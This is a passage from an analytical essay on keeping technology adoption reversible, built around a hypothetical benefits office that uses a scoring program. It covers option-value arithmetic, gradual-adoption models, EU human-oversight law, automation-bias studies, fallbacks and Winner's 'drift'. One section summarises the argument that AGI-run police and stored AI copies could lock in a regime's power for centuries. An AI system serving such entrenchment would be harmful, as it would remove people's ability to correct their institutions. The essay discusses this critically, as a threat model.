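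Most cases fall somewhere in between. Another city's results might show how accurate the program is, but they are weaker evidence of how this office's caseworkers will respond to its advice. Suppose the office might learn the truth by waiting a year, and if it doesn't, it adopts the program anyway and learns from using it. Waiting is then the better plan only if the chance of learning the truth during that year is above two thirds. Cities also learn nothing if they all wait for another to go first.

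The benefits office could also adopt the program in part. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when people can develop part of the land. The office could try the program on a tenth of its applications for a year. If gains, losses and removal costs all shrink in proportion, a good program gains 1 in the trial year and 90 afterwards, while a bad one loses 1.5 and costs 2 to remove. The average is about 62.7, almost as good as learning whether the program is good without having to try it.

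That figure is based on the assumption that people learn as much from a small trial as from full use. A year may be long enough to find out whether a program gives high scores to the wrong people, but it is probably too short to find out whether caseworkers will lose their skills. A trial in which they still decide nine out of ten applications themselves would hardly test for that loss.

The same arithmetic shows how much prediction Collingridge's remedy needs. Suppose a rival supplier offers a slightly better program, which gains 11 a year if it is good. Its faults take three years to show, so if it is bad, the office loses 45 before finding out and then pays 60 to leave. With a 30 per cent chance of a bad program, the rival is worth 45.5 on average, compared with 59.5 for the original, which is easier to correct. The rival is the better choice only if the chance of a bad program is below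 one in eight.

The manager therefore needs some idea of the risk, as Croy says, but only whether it is above or below one in eight. That is a much easier question than what the program will do over ten years. For a technology as new as the car in 1908, even the easier question may be too hard. Croy suggests that developers should then pursue several different options and make sure that some are easy to correct.

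### A model of gradual adoption

A benefits office can watch other cities try a program first, but when a technology spreads through every industry at once, there are fewer places to observe. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that could prove dangerous. A planner decides when each sector should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster occurs at an unpredictable time, and every sector using the new technology starts to suffer damage. Some sectors can switch back, but the others never can, and the damage grows as the technology improves.

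Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the main example, the planner starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous and that, if it is, a disaster will take 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, her estimate of the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40.

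She should let a sector switch when

yearly gain from the new technology > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × total loss if stuck

The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch to the new technology first. In the example, half of the sectors using it would be stuck with it after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years, and most sectors switch near the end. The formula implies that only about 3 per cent of sectors should have switched after 20 years, and 29 per cent after 30.

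If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes even longer, almost 60 years. This is because a technology that improves faster does more damage once a sector is stuck with it. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so losing a few years of them at the start matters less.

The result holds only where the damage would be greater than the benefit. In sectors with smaller damages, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the choice of a 3.8 per cent growth rate for the new technology, which is close to the planner's discount rate of 4 per cent a year. In the model, adoption falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. Furman's *Regulating AI* reports estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. The slower example adds 0.6 points, which is within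 that range, but the faster one adds 1.8, which is well above it.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the planner cares only about average results and learns equally fast however many sectors use the technology. The second assumption favours delay, as it did in the benefits office. They defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But they accept that early use may teach people about the dangers or how to avoid them, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Early use may also increase the risk.

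If the chance of being stuck is 5 per cent instead of 50 and everything else stays the same, the formula gives full adoption in about 15 years instead of 40. An economy that can easily reverse its choices has much less reason to make them slowly, which supports Collingridge's remedy.

Private firms adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. The benefits office has a similar problem, because applicants bear much of the harm from wrong refusals. If its manager counted only 5 of the 15 a year that a bad program costs, she would adopt at once whenever the exit cost was below about 18.3, instead of the correct 8.3.

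A tax on each sector, equal to the expected harm to everyone else, would correct this, but a government would need detailed information to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a simpler policy of barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting the others use it. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial.

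### Choices that could last for centuries

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that some sectors stay stuck forever. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could make some real-world choices last almost that long. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.

They use "lock-in" differently from the economists. For them, a feature of society locks in when the range of its likely long-run outcomes becomes much narrower. This can happen even if the feature isn't hard to change. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that people in power might be able to change a society but never want to.

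The central argument is about institutions. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and gives it control over armed forces and police made up of AI systems and robots. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all. If the working copies change as they learn, the government can load the original and use it to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

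MacAskill adds other ways today's choices might persist. Rulers could live indefinitely, or replace themselves with copies. People could design the values of their successors, most of whom he expects to be AI systems. Technology might eventually stop producing surprises that upset the existing order. He estimates that about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be, measured as variance, will disappear this century. This estimate is a personal judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

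A regime could secure its power in stages, without having a perfect method from the start. It might secure its power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether it works depends on how the chance of failure changes from one stage to the next. If the regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power at every stage, it is more likely than not to have lost it by the end of the seventh. If the chance starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

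One objection is that people have expected this kind of permanence before and been wrong. Nazi leaders promised a thousand-year Reich, but their regime fell after twelve years. In 1979 the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick wrote that the history of the twentieth century gave no grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. Ten years later, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe.

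MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't mean change will continue. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. Friction stops the ball, so the comparison holds only if something is slowing history down too. He argues that AI could do this by removing the causes of past change, such as the deaths of rulers, rebellion and foreign rivals.

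His historical examples support only part of this. The purges he lists by Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot do show that people with power try to make it last. But Hitler's and Pol Pot's regimes fell to foreign armies, and Stalin's successors denounced him three years after his death. The example that did have a lasting effect is the thirteenth-century Albigensian Crusade, which helped wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Destroying something can have permanent effects without the continued success that a regime needs to survive.

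The case for very long persistence therefore rests almost entirely on technology that does not yet exist. History gives it little support, but past failures are also weak evidence against it, because those rulers lacked police who could not die or change sides. Even a small chance of such persistence would matter a great deal if the effects lasted for thousands of years. People still should not conclude that they must hurry to settle society's values now, since MacAskill himself warns that a generation able to design its successors might lock in its own moral mistakes.

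### When an early rule becomes hard to change

The same problem arises with much more modest proposals. A rule that a government adopts early, to stop a technology from becoming entrenched, is itself an early choice. The government makes it when it knows least, and people then adapt to it.

The American mortgage rules that required Classic FICO and the English courts' presumption that computers work correctly both stayed in force for years after their weaknesses were known.

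*The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI*, an opinion piece, gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, which since 1970 has required American federal agencies to review the environmental effects of major projects. The piece argues that the law's drawbacks were obvious almost from the beginning, yet little was done to fix them for decades. Congress didn't add general deadlines and page limits for the reviews to the law until 2023. But the law may have lasted partly because many people value what it protects, so its survival, like QWERTY's, doesn't prove that the early choice was a mistake.

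In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be harder to regulate well than earlier new technologies, which governments regulated with mixed success. They describe one possible response, favoured by Adam Thierer and other libertarian writers, in which governments would enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise leave developers alone.

Waiting doesn't avoid an early choice. Existing laws also contain assumptions about machines, as the subpostmasters discovered, and companies adapt to having no rule much as they adapt to having one. The argument for waiting also applies to irreversible steps, which are different from policies about them. If a city delays its policy on a program while its offices keep using it and leave vacancies unfilled, its commitment to the program grows.

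Deciding early is less difficult if people separate two kinds of decision. One is choosing a design, such as the program every benefits office must use. The other is making sure that whichever design an office picks can be replaced later. A city that knows little about the available programs has a poor basis for the first decision, but it may know enough to make the second.

In the worked example, committing to the program with no way out was worth 25 on average, and adopting it with the option of leaving for 20 was worth 59.5. A rule guaranteeing that option would therefore be worth up to 34.5 to an office that had to adopt now. The city could make the rule without knowing whether the program was good. Arthur advises steering early, while a small subsidy can still decide the outcome, but that requires the government to know which technology it prefers.

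In 1787 the framers of the American constitution allowed later generations to amend it, but they restricted two kinds of amendment. No amendment before 1808 could let Congress stop the import of slaves, and no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The Senate rule still stands, so Wyoming has as many senators as California, which has more than sixty times as many people.

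Some commitments ought to be hard to reverse. An applicant's right to a hearing would be worth little if the office could suspend it whenever appeals became expensive, and investors may not buy thirty-year mortgages if the method of rating borrowers can change every year. Keeping designs replaceable also costs money, since a supplier that expects to lose a contract will charge more for it. A rule requiring replaceable designs can also become outdated, for example if it requires a data format that nobody uses any more.

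A rule about replacement is also useless unless the office can act on it. The figure of 34.5 holds only if someone notices a bad program within a year, the manager is willing to admit the mistake, and the office can still decide applications some other way. Even with a legal right to stop using the program, the office can't do so without practised caseworkers.

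## Measures that keep a handover reversible

Laws on automated decisions usually try to keep people in charge by requiring a person to oversee the program or review its answers. This requirement is meant to counter deference, because a caseworker who examines each recommendation can stop a wrong one before it goes out in a letter. The main drawback is the time this takes, and the rule fails when the caseworker doesn't have enough of it.

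### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets special duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including programs that assess people for public benefits. *Article 14* of the current text, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

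Article 14 does not require anyone to check every decision. It comes close only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even then, the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

Even a caseworker who knows about automation bias needs time to resist it. Her manager, rather than the supplier who controls what appears on her screen, decides how many files she has to close. Another article requires the office to choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority, but the Act sets no minimum time per file. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that effective oversight is also hard to define. An inspector would therefore struggle to prove that an office had broken the rule.

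The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as a benefits program, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Employers must now support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level.

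Systems that reach the market before the deadline get a further grace period until their design changes significantly. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a separate final date for systems meant for public authorities, and the Act sets that date at August 2030. A benefits office that buys an existing program in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before these duties apply, long enough to lose caseworkers and rewrite its forms around the score. The grace period also gives suppliers a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

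Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to avoid decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

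In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited how far an organisation can get around the word "solely" by adding a person at the end to sign. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score but, citing trade secrecy, would not say how it had weighed the facts. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

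According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans to almost every consumer whose credit score was too low. The EU court ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither the scoring agency nor the lender would have to explain the result. The agency could say it hadn't made a decision, and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

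Under the ruling, real authority matters more than the signature, but how strong the score's influence must be remains open, a question that Mondaq also raises. The case concerned a score from an outside company, so the ruling may not directly cover an office that runs its own program. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, offers one way to measure the influence. It defines *algorithmic sensitivity* by whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. The auditor who changed only the score on closed benefits files was measuring the same thing. If changing the score reversed nine decisions out of ten, the office could hardly claim that its caseworkers had made them.

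### Whether reviewers can do what the rules ask

Ben Green, the best-known critic of these rules, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that they share two flaws. People generally can't do the checking that the policies expect of them. The policies also legitimise bad systems, because officials assume that people can do this checking. An agency can buy a program that it could not otherwise defend, present the caseworker as the safeguard, and blame her when the program harms someone.

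Some evidence for the first flaw comes from an experiment that Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, in which people judged defendants with the help of a risk score. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, the participants' predictions were less accurate than those of the score alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the score widened racial disparities in some conditions. The two accounts differ on whether the score made people more accurate than they would have been without it. In another experiment, by Sele and Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

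Reviewers do sometimes overrule the machine, though. *Man and machine* describes a trial in which judges followed the recommendations only 70 per cent of the time. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. But *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined bail decisions in an American city and found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of the judges' overrulings were no better than random.

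The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* had a sample of 62 judges, so this group was only about six people. They may have been better at picking out what mattered in information the algorithm did not use. If caseworkers resembled these judges, letting everyone overrule the program would make the office's decisions worse, while letting nobody do so would waste the skill of the best reviewers. The office could instead give the power to caseworkers whose past overrides had been good, provided it checked them again on later cases, because a few people in any group will do well by luck.

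Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reached a more hopeful finding than Green when they studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment. A fault made the software show some wrong risk scores, and staff followed its recommendations less often when the score shown was wrong. Staff had also dealt with the call itself, so they may have known things that made a wrong score look odd. A caseworker who sees only the program's screen would not have that information.

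These results weaken Green's first claim but not his second. Some people can review a program well under good conditions, but a law that only requires a reviewer doesn't ensure that the reviewer is capable or that the conditions are good. Green has since stressed workload. He told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

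He proposes *institutional oversight*. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human review works, then get public approval before adopting the system. This would catch a scheme like Robodebt, because officials knew about its legal problem beforehand. It works less well for faults that appear only in use, because the agency would need approval before it could run the trial that produces the evidence. A small, temporary trial with its own approval would avoid this problem.

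*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisation first and of interface design second. It distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from those "on the loop", who step in on exceptions, and those "over the loop", who set goals and review overall results. The four remaining caseworkers in the benefits office have time to read fewer than half of the applications properly, so they can't be in the loop for every case. The office would be more honest if it said so and assigned some of their hours to checking a random sample.

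Better reviewers would still leave applicants with little say. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that it also matters whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. A caseworker may review a refusal carefully without learning that the applicant's landlord entered the wrong rent.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

An interface can make a caseworker record her own decision before it shows the program's, which interrupts the anchoring seen in the pathology experiment. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, with 199 participants choosing how to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this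 reliance most, so an office that surveys its staff may well remove a feature that protects applicants.

Relying less on a machine can also mean ignoring good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task. But when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. A sample of 19 is small, but the result suggests that when a caseworker disagrees with the machine, the case should go automatically to a second caseworker.

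People who answer before seeing the advice can still give way to it later. In the aircraft experiment, the West Point cadets and the civilians all answered first, and wrong advice still led some of them to abandon a right answer. Nobody in that experiment saw the advice first, so it can't show how much answering first helped.

Explanations are supposed to help a reviewer see when the machine is wrong, but research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice without making them more accurate. A plausible reason is that people can take an explanation as evidence of competence without checking it. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people use explanations well when checking them takes less effort than doing the task. A chart of forty factors and their weights probably won't help a reviewer much, but "Refused because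 income exceeds the limit" is useful if the payslip is one click away.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without professional experience to decide whether prisoners should get parole. Each participant worked alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a fairness explanation, which was a picture of how ethnically biased the AI was. Their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the pictures than when they worked alone, but only marginally less than with recommendations without pictures.

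Because of the study's design, this result is limited evidence about explanations. The researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance, so the advice alone could account for much of the gain over people working unaided. They also generated the bias figures at random, half of them high and half low. The pictures therefore gave participants no accurate information about the AI, and any benefit from them probably came from reminding participants to think about fairness. A written reminder might have worked as well and would cost less.

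Another remedy is to keep reviewers alert. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters. A benefits office shouldn't buy a bad program for this reason, because its extra mistakes would harm applicants. Airports have a better method, in which software inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. The office could likewise plant a few wrong recommendations a week and stop any resulting letters before they go out. It would learn how many its caseworkers catch, though they might start looking for the planted errors and neglect real ones that look different.

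### Practice without the machine

Caseworkers need regular practice deciding applications without the machine, because interface changes don't help someone who no longer knows how to decide one. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots similar practice by having them fly by hand in suitable conditions, after it found an increase in handling errors.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom did so. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. Staff in the benefits office should therefore practise weighing doubtful payslips as well as keying in applications by hand.

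Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. The evidence that any schedule of unaided practice works is still weak. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors performed with the software off, but did not test whether planned sessions without it would have prevented a loss of skill. In Park and colleagues' simulation, unaided practice on a fifth of tasks slowed the decline but did not stop it.

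The benefits office can calculate how much time practice would take and how many errors it would add. Suppose the office hides the score on 100 randomly chosen applications a week. At twenty minutes each, they take about 33 hours. With the accuracy figures used earlier, 80 per cent for a caseworker and 90 per cent for the program, caseworkers would get about ten more of the 100 wrong than the program would. The office can reduce this harm by revealing the score before the letter goes out and giving every disagreement to a second caseworker. The first caseworker and the program would disagree on about 26 files, which adds nearly 9 hours. The total of 42 hours is 30 per cent of the four caseworkers' time.

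Managers will be tempted to cancel the sessions in a busy week, which is also when caseworkers lean on the program most.

### A fallback and a comparison

A *manual fallback* is a way of doing the work if the program stops. It makes the program easier to abandon. Ministers could drop England's grading algorithm within days partly because they already had the teachers' grades. The benefits office would need practised staff, current instructions and files that still contain the reasons for past decisions. The fallback need not handle the program's full workload, but if the program failed, the four caseworkers would need a way to find the most urgent cases in the growing backlog without the score.

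Organizations often write fallback plans without testing them. In May 2017 the WannaCry computer virus locked machines across England's National Health Service, and some staff went back to pen and paper. The National Audit Office later found that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it locally. The benefits office could test its own plan by switching the program off for a day every few months. This would delay some payments, but it would show whether anyone still has the old forms.

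*Parallel running* means using two methods on the same cases and comparing their answers. It lets the office keep checking whether the program works well. The American mortgage companies did something similar when they published new credit scores for past loans. The 100 practice files already provide a comparison, as long as caseworkers decide before they see the score. After four weeks the office would have 400 such files. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, that is enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 3 percentage points.

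That margin holds only if somebody can establish the right answer. The second caseworker looks only at disagreements, so the office would miss cases where the first caseworker and the program made the same mistake, about 2 in 100 if their mistakes are unrelated. To catch these, the office should also re-examine some files on which they agreed. Running two complete systems side by side gives more information but costs far more, and it can drag on, as the British police have found with their old computer and its successor.

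### Expiry dates and the right to leave

If the city's permission to use the program expires after two years unless the council renews it, someone has to decide whether to keep using it. No one made that decision when the supplier's update began filling in the form. The default matters as much here as it does on a caseworker's screen. A manager has more reason to look at the evidence when a contract ends unless she acts than when it renews unless she objects.

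Expiry dates have a mixed record. The US Congress set an end date for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, renewed them repeatedly, then let three lapse in March 2020. The Post Office's contract for Horizon also had end dates, but the Post Office kept extending it for lack of an alternative. An expiry date therefore needs a working fallback, and the review has to begin early enough to prepare one. The date also needs a council willing to keep to it. Europe's AI Act shows how easily lawmakers can move a deadline when the people who must meet it are not ready.

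Contracts can make it cheaper to change supplier. The contract should give the office copies of all its data in a form that others can read, including the original applications, the recommendations, any decisions to overrule them, and the caseworkers' reasons. It should also provide a record of which version of the program made each recommendation, advance notice of updates, and help with moving to a new supplier at an agreed price. Such terms are easier to get before signing. The Post Office had to add them to the Horizon contract years afterwards.

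The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers of most cloud services leave with no more than two months' notice, and from January 2027 suppliers may not charge them for switching. Custom-built services have exemptions. The rules may change, because a separate package on data and cybersecurity is still under negotiation. The law firm Freshfields expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

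A right to switch suppliers weakens lock-in, but it doesn't return any decisions to people. It is also less useful if a rival can train its program only on files that the old program shaped, so the office should keep records of some decisions that caseworkers made without the score.

### A checklist for the benefits office

A low overrule rate could mean that the machine's decisions are usually right or that caseworkers have stopped reading the files. Planted errors help to show which, because caseworkers who still read the files will keep catching them.

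The office can measure how often overrulings are right by giving a sample of the files to experienced caseworkers who don't know what the program or the first caseworker decided. If 80 of 100 sampled overrulings turn out to be right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. The sample should include refusals that nobody appealed.

| Risk | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
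| Caseworkers sign without reading | Overrule rate and share of planted errors caught | Both fall together |
| Overruling does more harm than good | Accuracy of overrulings in a blind sample | Under half are right, if both kinds of error are equally bad |
| The score settles the case | Decisions that change when an auditor alters only the score | More change than when she alters a fact that ought to matter |
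| Reviewers lack time | Files closed per caseworker per hour | More than three, at twenty minutes a file |
| Skill fades | Accuracy on random files without the score | Falls below its level when practice began |
| The program gets worse | Its accuracy on those same files | Falls, especially after an update |
| The fallback no longer works | Applications decided in a day with the program off | Fewer than the number of urgent cases |
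| Leaving becomes harder | Other systems and rules that use the score | The count rises between renewals |
| The supplier can't be replaced | Time a rival needs to load a test copy of the data | Longer than the contract's notice period |

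## Deliberate steering or drift

Someone has to decide to check each item on the benefits office's checklist. Langdon Winner, the political theorist who applied the word "drift" to technology, doubted that societies often make such decisions. One of his examples in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland whom the anthropologist Pertti Pelto had studied.

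In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, and the herders soon bought their own. They could now round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to the animals, and tame reindeer went back to the wild. The herds shrank sharply, possibly because being chased by snowmobiles put too much strain on pregnant females. Many families couldn't afford to buy and run the machines, so they sold their animals and gave up herding. Inequality grew very quickly in what had been a highly equal community.

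The herders knew why they wanted snowmobiles. At no point did they consider whether they wanted a more unequal community.

### What Winner meant by drift

Winner suggested *technological drift* as a better name for what other writers called determinism, the view that technology drives social change and leaves people little choice. In a drifting society, people develop many technologies for narrow reasons, and the technologies "act and interact in countless ways beyond the anticipations of any person or institution". The combined result is not predetermined, and nobody controls it, even though someone still controls each machine.

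Ignorance is only part of the reason. Some effects are impossible to foresee, but anyone could have predicted that cities would get noisier, and governments could have limited the noise before it damaged people's health. Winner thought people seldom take such precautions because they expect a new technology to do more than its makers planned. They hope for good surprises and accept the bad ones as necessary. He admitted that a world in which technologies did only what people intended would be much poorer.

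He called this unreflective acceptance *somnambulism*, or sleepwalking. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he wrote that "we so willingly sleepwalk through the process of reconstituting the conditions of human existence". People ask whether a new device is convenient, profitable or more efficient than the last one. They discover its other effects only later, as if they had signed a contract before seeing its terms. The manager of the hypothetical benefits office made a conscious decision to buy the score, but she judged it only as a way to get through the files.

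Winner also described *reverse adaptation*, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His example was the multiple-choice test that American universities used to select students. Because a computer marked it, it couldn't measure how well anyone wrote. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the test left it out. The test was supposed to measure how well pupils were being educated, but in time a good education came to mean one that produced good scores.

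The benefits office could change its aims in the same way. Its original aim was to pay everyone who was eligible. The program can report how many files it closed within two days but not how many eligible people it refused, so the manager puts the number of closed files in her annual report and later makes it the target.

Reverse adaptation is harder to identify than drift, because people also change their aims for good reasons. Someone who gets a telephone may come to care more about keeping in touch with distant relatives, and hardly anyone would call that a corruption of her original purpose. One test is whether people would still endorse the new aim when reminded of the old one, which the manager probably would not.

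### The case for steering

If nobody chose the overall result, nobody compared it with the alternatives. It might still be good, but only by luck. The people it harms also had no say. The Skolt families who lost their herds did not vote on snowmobiles, and no applicant attended the meetings at which the benefits office bought a score, froze hiring and accepted an update.

In a democracy, people are supposed to deal with such problems by forming groups to defend their interests. Winner objected that these groups often form too late. People may not know that a technology threatens them until it has already done damage, some of it irreversible, and by then they can only ask for compensation. He called this the politics of shutting the barn door after the horses have left. The subpostmasters wronged in the Horizon scandal fit his description closely, since many of them did not know for years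 that there were other victims.

Steering early would avoid this, if people knew how to do it. Winner listed some rules that a reader might expect him to propose, but he did not find them very compelling, because older technologies are already in place and nobody knows how to replace them with something very different. Under these rules, the people who will live with a technology should help design it, non-experts should be able to understand it, it should be easy to change, and people should prefer technologies that make them less dependent.

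Winner's more original suggestion was to disconnect a system for a while and study what happens, a method he called *epistemological Luddism*. A benefits office that switched its program off for a day to test its fallback would be doing something similar. Winner, however, wanted people to find out what they had come to depend on, then decide whether to reconnect the system at all.

### Bringing users into the design

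*Technology assessment*, the study of a technology's likely effects on society, was the standard method of steering technology when Winner wrote. The US Congress created an office for it in 1972 and closed the office in 1995. Winner complained that assessors assumed the technology was coming anyway and studied only its effects. He compared them to people who get up after a bulldozer has run over them and carefully measure the tread marks.

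Dutch researchers, among them Arie Rip and Johan Schot, developed a version that partly answers him. In *constructive technology assessment*, designers meet users and other affected people while they can still change the design. Scandinavian trade unions had tried something similar in the early 1980s in the UTOPIA project. Typographers feared that computers would make their skills worthless, so they worked with researchers on page-layout tools that would use those skills. They tested the tools with cardboard and plywood mock-ups before anyone had built them.

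A mock-up would have helped the benefits office. A caseworker who tried out a cardboard screen offering only "pay" and "refuse" would soon have asked for a "telephone the applicant" button. But she could not have predicted an update four years later that filled in the decision automatically. The office would have to consult people again at each major change, and the applicants with time to attend consultations would not be typical of all applicants.

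### Protective technologies first

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different kind of steering, *differential technological development*, in which people try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. For example, a government might fund vaccines and disease monitoring before research that makes viruses easier to engineer. It would only have to decide which technologies should come first, without predicting how each will change society.

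Suppose an AI system becomes dangerous when its capability reaches 100, and adequate protection also requires a score of 100. Capability is now at 60 and protection at 40, and both rise by 10 a year. The system becomes dangerous in four years, but protection takes six years to become adequate, which leaves a gap of two years. Raising the growth of protection to 15 a year, or slowing the growth of capability to about 6.7 a year, would close the gap.

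The second remedy fails if capability and protection depend on each other. Researchers may need capable systems to learn how to make them safe. If slowing capability to 6 a year also slowed protection to 6, the danger would arrive in 6.7 years and the protection in 10, so the gap would grow to more than three years. The same technology can also be both protective and dangerous, as with a program that finds security holes, which defenders and attackers can both use.

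### Why drift may work better than planning

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to doubt that anyone could steer well. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that an economy depends on facts about particular times and places. Millions of people each know a few of these facts, and no planner can collect them all. In Hayek's example, when a source of tin disappears, the price rises and thousands of users economise without needing to know why. A committee choosing one program for every benefits office would have the planner's problem, since it might not know that one town's applicants are mostly fruit pickers whose income varies with the harvest. If each office chooses for itself, some may find arrangements that no committee would have thought of, and others can copy them.

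Hayek also undermines the complaint that nobody chose the overall result. Nobody chose English or the custom of using money. He described such things as the results of human action but not of human design, and he thought they often worked better than anything a designer could have produced. The lack of an overall choice is therefore not a fault in itself, and supporters of steering also have to show that the result is bad or wrongs someone.

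In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. They don't follow the textbook method of ranking their values, listing every possible policy and working out all the consequences. Lindblom thought the officials were right, because they know roughly what a small change will do from having made similar changes before, and can notice and correct a mistake fairly soon. He also expected almost every important interest to have a watchdog that would object when a policy neglected it.

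Adam Thierer, the best-known recent advocate of leaving developers alone, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking first. Anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a convincing case that the harm would be serious. Otherwise, society can deal with problems if they appear. He thinks that a policy built around the worst case prevents the best cases, and that nobody can count the inventions it prevented. His favourite example is the commercial internet, which grew quickly in the United States after the government decided in the 1990s not to require permission for new services. Thierer examines and defends the hope for good surprises that Winner thought was unexamined.

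Steering also gives power to whoever does it. Suppose a safety rule requires a 2-million-dollar audit. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns 2 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns 4 million. The larger company may therefore welcome the rule. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. A government could also abuse this power by approving only the systems that suit it.

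### Which objections need mistakes to be correctable

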